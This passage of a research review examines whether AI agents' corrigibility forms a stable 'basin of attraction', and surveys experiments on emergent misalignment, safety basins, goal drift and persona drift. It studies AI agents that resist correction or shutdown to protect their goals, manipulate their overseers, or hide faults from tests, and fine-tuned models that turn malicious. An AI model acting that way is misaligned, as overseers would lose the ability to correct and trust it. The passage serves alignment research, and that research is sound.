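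So nearly corrigible agents have to welcome correction, and each round of revision has to remove errors faster than it adds them. Christiano called his picture a simplification and accepted that some small changes to an agent would still push it out of the basin. He thought designers should look for kinds of agent whose likely successors stay in it. He also granted that corrigibility learned through training could fail in new situations if the training doesn't carry over.

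### Is the bottom of the valley a good place?

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, objected that the overseers have faults too. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or fall for messages that an AI has optimized to persuade them. People and a corrigible AI form a larger system that starts with a distorted version of what the people would value if they thought more carefully. For this system to end up with good values, human values need a broad basin of their own. But if they have one, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with mistakes and recover, which removes much of the advantage Christiano claimed for corrigibility.

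One reply to Dai was that the basin might be wide in some directions and thin in others. People who reason well could correct many mistaken values, but bad habits of reasoning would be harder to correct. Another reply was that a corrigible AI at least keeps people's options open, whereas an AI that learns values directly could make its first guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers who reason badly could also make their mistakes permanent, and that people might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned before relying on it.

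An AI could also change the people who are supposed to correct it. If it gradually persuaded them to approve of whatever it did, they would stop correcting it and the arrangement would be stable. Christiano's agent would avoid this because people today would object, but it would have to recognize manipulation even when the change is slow and every step looks reasonable. Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that strong corrigibility therefore depends on working out human values, especially when an AI's decisions are powerful and have long-term effects. In reply, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely.

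Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, have since precisely defined one version, which they call shutdown instructability. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. A definition like this helps to specify the target of the basin, but it does not show that agents which nearly meet it will move closer to it.

### Does deference survive greater intelligence?

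Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the basin would persist as an agent became smarter. An agent might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Yudkowsky compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is a prime number and reasons well about everything else. Such a mind is possible, but it would be hard to produce through training, because almost any improvement in its reasoning would tend to expose the error.

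The comparison is imperfect because an agent can discover that 51 is 3 × 17, but no calculation shows that it ought to reject correction. Deference resembles a mistake only if it interferes with another of the agent's goals. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how an agent reasons, so the agent would not treat it as a separate principle to reconsider. He also expected smarter agents to get better at predicting what their overseers want.

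Yudkowsky's worry is stronger for agents that defer only because they are uncertain. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, so it has a reason to let the person decide. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes how this reason may disappear once the agent has learned all it can, a problem called "fully updated deference".

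Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting alone is worth 2 on average. If the overseer judges such plans correctly 95% of the time, asking first is worth 5.5. But when the agent is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking only 9.4. The agent stops asking once it is more than 95% sure, because it then trusts its own judgement more than the overseer's. If its confidence comes from a wrong model of human preferences, it will stop asking even though that is when it most needs correction.

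Christiano's agent switches off because its overseer prefers that, whether or not it learns anything new from the button press, so it does not depend on uncertainty in this way. Christiano considered agents much more fragile if they are corrigible only as a means to some further end, since a slight difference in values could make them their overseers' adversaries.

### Faults that testing cannot find

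Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that engineers improve things by testing and repairing them, but expects this process to stop working too early. He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. You can find and fix leaks there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once it passes every test on the lake, more testing there won't reveal the remaining faults.

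For an AI agent, the disturbance might come after it has helped to run ten large research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself. It may then be able to pursue aims that were previously out of reach, or it may examine a helpful habit and decide to drop it. An agent that behaves well by imagining what a wiser overseer would say might stop behaving well once it judges that it knows more than any overseer. Earlier tests might not reveal any of these faults. Training the agent against each bad behaviour that people notice may also hide a fault without removing it.

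Some errors have a return rate of zero. Suppose an agent starts with 0.3 units of visible error and 0.1 of hidden error, and each round of revision halves only the visible error. After five rounds, the visible error has fallen by 97% to about 0.01, but the hidden error is still 0.1. People who measured only the visible error would think the agent was close to perfect. This is worse than the slow recovery of rare species in a community, because the hidden error does not shrink at all.

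In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that the agent might report such faults itself, if it noticed its motives changing while it was still partly corrigible and warned people in time. Human beliefs can change in stages like this, as when people slowly lose their religion. Gillen agreed that some faults could develop gradually, but expected many to take effect as soon as the agent noticed them. He also agreed that better ways of inspecting AI systems would improve the odds somewhat.

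The disagreement is about how quickly an agent's motives could change. If they change over weeks, people may have time to respond to the agent's warnings, but if they change within one line of reasoning, people may see no warning. Gillen's examples show how a sudden change could happen. His conclusion that the approach is almost certain to fail rests on his estimate of how many such faults would pass every test, which is much harder to check than the examples.

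### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms proposed training an agent to have corrigibility as its only goal, a strategy he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Earlier proposals often gave an agent another goal, such as making the world good, and added corrigibility as a constraint. Harms explains in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the other goal gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot improve the world while it is switched off. An agent whose only aim is to empower the people in charge, without manipulating them, would not have this reason to resist.

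Harms also expects a basin of attraction, because an almost-corrigible agent would not protect its remaining flaws. Unlike Christiano, he thinks developers would have to aim for corrigibility directly, because training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences would not automatically produce it.

CAST answers part of Yudkowsky's objection by removing the other goals that deference would obstruct, but it still needs training to produce a single goal, or something close to it. Gillen also warns that when people and the agent design its next version together, the agent might gain from letting them make certain mistakes, and only its aversion to manipulation would stop it. He reports some success in putting his wider argument to Harms. According to the interview, essentially nobody has tested CAST in practice, so its basin remains a theoretical prediction.

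*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead changes the reward an agent gets for accepting an update to its goals. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block the update without penalty, and receives that amount when it accepts. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 if it blocks the update and 4 if it accepts. Under the new rule, accepting also brings 10, so the agent gains nothing by blocking, and gets less if blocking carries any penalty.

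This removes a reason for the agent to resist correction, but it does not by itself give the agent a reason to look for its own faults, so people still have to find them. In the invented model, the method could keep agents with large errors from resisting, but it would not produce the active help that Christiano and Harms expect.

### Goals that protect themselves

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, in a passage Christiano later quoted, that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, which implies that most agents will resist correction. A utility function scores outcomes, and a maximizer chooses the action it expects to score highest.

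Suppose an agent's only goal is to plant trees, and it expects to plant 100. If its developers changed its goal to building houses, it would plant 5 trees and build 80 houses. Under its present goal, the change means 95 fewer trees and the houses have no value, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. A minor correction that meant only one fewer tree would give it a much weaker reason, but it would still resist if resisting didn't reduce the number of trees it planted.

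This argument implies that an agent will try to prevent a change to its goal, but not that it will return to the old goal after a change. If the developers succeed, the agent has the same reason to defend its new goal of building houses. The old goal can come back only if the agent or someone else has kept a record of it. An agent could, for example, store three copies of its goal and restore any copy that differed from the other two. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance of losing two or more would be about 0.03%, whether the goal was right or wrong.

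Such an agent would be robust in both ways that Flint's program distinguishes. It would reach its goal despite obstacles, and it would keep the goal when people tried to change it. Neither kind of robustness would make the goal good, just as a turbid lake can be as resilient as a clear one.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions when a utility function includes preferences about the function itself, but saw them as somewhat pathological. Christiano expects them to be the normal case, since people will have preferences about whether their agents accept correction. In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes another exception, an agent that tries to satisfy its future utility functions as well as its present one. Such an agent could accept a new goal because achieving it would also count as success. These exceptions show that an agent can be intelligent without protecting its goals,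 but not which kind of agent training will produce.

Resistance could also begin before developers have finished teaching an agent its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. An agent that understood its training well enough could then try to keep a half-learned goal, and a basin would form around that goal too early.

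### What each side would have to show

Christiano and Harms need to show that the agents developers can build start inside the basin, and that revision removes errors faster than it creates them, including errors that tests miss. The basin also has to persist as the agent becomes more intelligent. And if Dai is right, the goals at its lowest point have to be ones people would still endorse after careful thought, which depends on the overseers as well as the agent.

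Those who expect agents to protect their goals must instead show that training tends to produce maximizers whose goals concern the world and not their overseers' wishes. The danger is serious only if such agents can also resist correction without giving up much. Otherwise, an agent with a slightly wrong goal might accept a small change. Gillen's objection could hold without maximizers, but only if hidden faults are common enough to survive many rounds of repair.

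Researchers could compare these claims by giving agents a range of faulty goals, letting people who don't know the faults revise the agents several times, and measuring how many recover. As with basin stability, the result would depend on which disturbances they chose. If they planted only faults that ordinary tests can reveal, almost every agent might recover, but that wouldn't address Gillen's objection.

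## What do experiments on language models show about recovery and regime change?

Researchers have disturbed language models in two of the three spaces from the previous section, by changing a model's parameters and by changing the text it works from. They often describe the results with words such as "basin", "elasticity" and "attractor", but the experiments do not always measure what those words mean in ecology. A test for two regimes in a model's parameters would start from different parameters and do further training on the same examples, because those examples are the outside condition.

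### A safe region with nothing to pull a model back

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and moved each model's parameters in random directions by up to half their overall size. They then gave the altered models 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing after small changes but stopped beyond a certain distance, in what the paper describes as a step-like drop, whereas performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually. The researchers called the safe region around each model a "safety basin".

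Like ecological resilience, the width of this region is a measure of size, but the region is not a basin of attraction because nothing moves an altered model back towards the centre. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines a model as inside the basin if its safety score is on the right side of a chosen limit. People therefore choose where the edge is, just as they set the limit on algae for safe swimming in a lake.

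The drop may also look steeper than it is. Peng and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next word. If the probability that an answer begins with a refusal falls smoothly from 60% to 40%, the recorded answer switches from refusal to compliance at 50%. A sharp drop across all 80 requests then shows only that their answers switch at similar distances.

Tests with random changes are also weak evidence about the effects of deliberate ones. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random change typically moves only about 1/84,000 of its length along any one chosen direction. So a model could withstand large random changes and still lose its safety after a small change in a harmful direction. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) with ten harmful examples was enough to undermine a model's refusals.

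Their measure of the basin, VISAGE, averages the safety of the randomly altered models. Models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning, so the measure had some predictive value, but the researchers compared only four models. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same score to compare methods of repairing a model's safety. A high score there means that the repaired model stays safe when random noise is added to its parameters, but not necessarily that it would stay safe after another round of harmful training.

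### Do models spring back to their earlier behaviour?

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then align it with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models are elastic and tend to revert to their pre-trained behaviour. In their theory, new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They compared this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

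To test the idea, researchers trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were nearing their pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in models with more parameters, up to 7 billion, and more pre-training.

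A faster fall does not by itself mean a higher return rate. Suppose two models have scores of 90 and 70, and each loses a tenth of its distance to 50 at every step. The higher-scoring model loses 4 points in the first step and the other loses 2, although their return rates are identical. In this example, the model that starts higher would always stay higher, so it is more interesting that the better-trained models ended up worse.

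The bigger difficulty is that the researchers trained the model on unsafe examples, which would push it towards unsafe answers even if it had no tendency to return to them. A cleaner test would be to continue training on neutral text and see whether safe behaviour fades. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which harmless fine-tuning did weaken safety, and those studies are closer to this test than their own experiment is.

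In their other experiment, the researchers saved a model at three stages of alignment. They trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1% to 30%. They concluded that returning a model to an earlier stage is easier than moving it forward. But the error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the gap could arise if earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

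Even if the theory is right, elasticity would be only engineering resilience, because a spring has a single resting place. That resilience would belong to the pre-trained behaviour that developers are trying to change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and suggests that the training examples that do most to trigger the reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

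### A narrow push and a broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a change that looks much more like a regime shift. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. They attribute it to characters that a model learns to imitate during pre-training. A villain or a sarcastic adviser would give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens that character, and the model then imitates it when answering other questions.

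The researchers varied the disturbance by changing the share of incorrect examples in a set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. But an internal feature they call the "toxic persona" was already more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, so the model was changing before its misalignment score rose above zero. The score counted only answers that met strict criteria for malicious or illegal content, so a gradual change could look sudden.

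Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a smoother relationship between misalignment and how well models had learned the bad examples. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the training error fell. This gives no reason to assume a threshold, though it doesn't rule one out.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a different end state, in which a model learns to give risky financial advice but otherwise behaves well. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with several schedules for the size of its training steps, which might have led it to different solutions. No schedule clearly improved the model's behaviour outside financial advice at the same or lower training error. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all misaligned.

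Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and co-workers found the general change easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. This is plausible, because a narrowly misaligned model has to learn both to give bad advice and where to stop giving it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that fine-tuning uses directions in the model's internal activity that already represent different characters. But the general change could still be easy to reverse with good training, even if it is more stable than the narrow one under bad training.

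The same 2026 work describes attempts to block misalignment while the bad training continued. In one earlier study, a mild penalty on the misaligned features failed by the second pass through the data because training bypassed it. In another, the model came to express the unwanted trait through different internal directions. Completely removing the relevant directions still worked after a second pass. Parallel routes can therefore preserve bad behaviour as well as good, much as several feedbacks keep a turbid lake turbid.

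### What a quick cure measures

Wang and colleagues quickly reversed most of the misalignment in the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers by training it on secure code. After 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions counted as misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

This measures how quickly the model recovers under corrective training. It does not show that the original good behaviour was hard to disturb, since bad examples had already changed it. It also does not show that the misaligned state had a small basin. Training on entirely correct examples could restore a model whether or not it had two regimes under mixed ones. In the same way, cutting the phosphorus inflow to the model lake to zero would clear the water even if the lake had two regimes at a moderate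 inflow.

A test for hysteresis would train an ordinary copy and a misaligned copy of a language model on the same mixture of data, for example with 10% incorrect health advice, until both stopped changing. If the ordinary copy stayed well behaved and the misaligned copy stayed misaligned, that mixture would support two regimes. If they ended up behaving alike, the test would show no sign of a second regime at that mixture. Repeating it with more and less incorrect advice would show where each regime ends.

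Recovery was also less complete than the main result suggests. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours decreased, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A model can look healthy on the most visible measure before its other behaviours recover, much as an ecological community can look healthy before its rare species recover. Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

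Researchers can also change the behaviour without any training by adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, a method called steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used steering on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. This shows that the features help cause the behaviour, but it doesn't measure return speed or basin size. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, so when it stops, the model has nothing to recover from in parameter space.

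Following a model through training would give better evidence of a threshold than comparing it before and after. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes this as a next step. Researchers would track how the model represents different characters as misalignment develops, and compare it with a model that receives harmless training. If they found a sudden jump, they would still need to run the test with two copies, because a system with one regime can also change steeply.

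### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Text can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* with agents that managed a simulated investment portfolio. The agents' standing instructions gave them a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The researchers then disturbed the agents in two ways.

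In one experiment, language model agents received news and emails for 30 simulated quarters that argued for a goal competing with their own. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that an agent invested according to its own goal, so a fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gave a score of 0.2. Agents told simply to reduce emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximize profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Stronger wording of the goal reduced the drift considerably. Because the pressure continued throughout, these scores measure resistance rather than recovery.

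The other experiment comes closer to measuring a basin. Agents had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. A longer profit phase was a larger disturbance, and the agents then had ten quarters to return. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after profit phases of only 16 quarters.

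These results give a rough lower limit on how large a disturbance Claude 3.5 Sonnet could absorb, but they show little about how quickly it recovered. The purchase score covers all ten quarters, so an agent that invested wrongly for three quarters and then recovered completely would get the same score, 0.3, as one that put 30% of its money in the wrong stocks throughout. Ten quarters may also be too short to distinguish an agent that recovers slowly from one that never will.

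To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. This mostly caused much less drift, so length alone was a poor explanation. Agents drifted more when the record contained many examples of them answering with nonsense, which suggests that they copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

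When an agent copies its own recent actions, the feedback need not create a second regime. Suppose an agent's chance of a wrong action is 5% plus 0.8 times the share of wrong actions in its recent record. From any starting record, that share settles at 25%. Suppose instead that the agent follows the majority of its recent actions. It goes wrong 5% of the time when most were right, and 95% of the time when most were wrong. This agent has two regimes, with a threshold where half of its recent actions are wrong. Researchers could tell these two kinds of agent apart by starting many copies with different shares of wrong actions and letting each continue without further pressure.

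Arike and colleagues ran a similar small test in which agents continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to make wrong purchases when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. The starting record seemed to matter, but most differences were not statistically significant and the gap between the two models remained large. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a successor study, also concerns how contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals.

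### Drifting out of character

Developers usually train a model to speak as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity while it answered normally and while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. The difference between the normal activity and the average across the roles defined an axis, which they could use to measure how far the model was from its usual character.

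They then had another AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when asked for help with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the conversation was about the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. In separate tests, models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer harmful questions, although some characters far from it were harmless.

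The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, a disturbance has little lasting effect, and a model would return to its earlier position as soon as the conversation changed.

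These figures can't show whether a model's position depends only on the latest message or also on its earlier position. If it depended entirely on the latest message, and the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.8, the message would explain all of the position and exactly 10% of the change in position. But a model that held on to its earlier position could also produce a strong link between message and position, because a conversation that has already drifted tends to lead to more messages of the same kind. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the messages depend on the earlier conversation. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate the two influences.

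One of their case studies is a partial test of recovery. They told the model Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of illegal financial information, which moved it far from the assistant end of the axis. Ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back, which the researchers describe as an "Assistant attractor". Its behaviour recovered only partly. Once its position was back in the normal range, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials, having consistently complied before. The ordinary questions themselves pushed the model towards the assistant character, so the case does not show what it would have done without them.

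Lu and colleagues also kept models in character with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis and raises any lower value to that minimum. In two of the models, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on requests that relied on role-playing, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Capping prevents one kind of departure from the character, but these results don't measure how well a model would recover without it.

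### When two copies talk to each other

The user in these conversations was also part of the system. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was conscious, the model encouraged the belief, and the next messages went further. Such a loop between user and model could have two regimes even if the model alone had only one.

The loop is easiest to see when a model talks to a copy of itself. In May 2025, Anthropic described a recurring pattern of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The conversations turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and mystical themes, and sometimes ended in near silence. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's statement that the pattern emerged without training intended to produce it. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview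 with Bowman and Fish, the interviewer likened the pattern to a feedback loop.

Such a loop can amplify a slight tendency. If each message is 10% more effusive than the one before, effusiveness grows about 17-fold over 30 messages. If a person talks with the same model instead, and each of their replies is 10% less effusive than the model's last message, the two effects almost cancel. The end state of a self-conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with people.

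Similar endings across many conversations are evidence of an attractor under those conditions, but they don't show how large a disturbance the end state could absorb. To test that, researchers would have to interrupt a conversation that had reached the end state, for example by asking for a train timetable, and see whether the two copies of the model returned to mysticism.

The pattern also varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity, and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. The most common topic isn't necessarily the most common end state, but the differences suggest that the attractor is a property of particular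 models rather than of language models in general.

### What these tests leave out for newer agents

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and no models that reason at length before answering. The later self-conversations included a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it had no task in which it could keep or lose a goal.

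Current agents can work for much longer than the trading agents did, and some save notes for later sessions. None of the experiments above planted an error in an agent's notes and followed it through later sessions, or tested whether one agent's drift spreads to others that read its work. The experiments also did not let agents revise their own goals or train their successors, so they provide no direct evidence about the basin that Christiano and Harms expect around corrigibility.

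Some of these tests would need little new equipment. Researchers could give an agent a long programming task with a clear limit, such as a set of files it must not change, and insert one to fifty false records of the agent breaking that limit. They would then end the disturbance and let the agent work for several times as long as the disturbance had lasted. The time until the agent kept to the limit again would measure its return speed, and the largest number of false records from which it recovered would measure its basin for that kind of disturbance. If the share of agents that recovered fell abruptly, researchers would have reason to look for a threshold by checking whether the remaining agents ever recovered when given more time.
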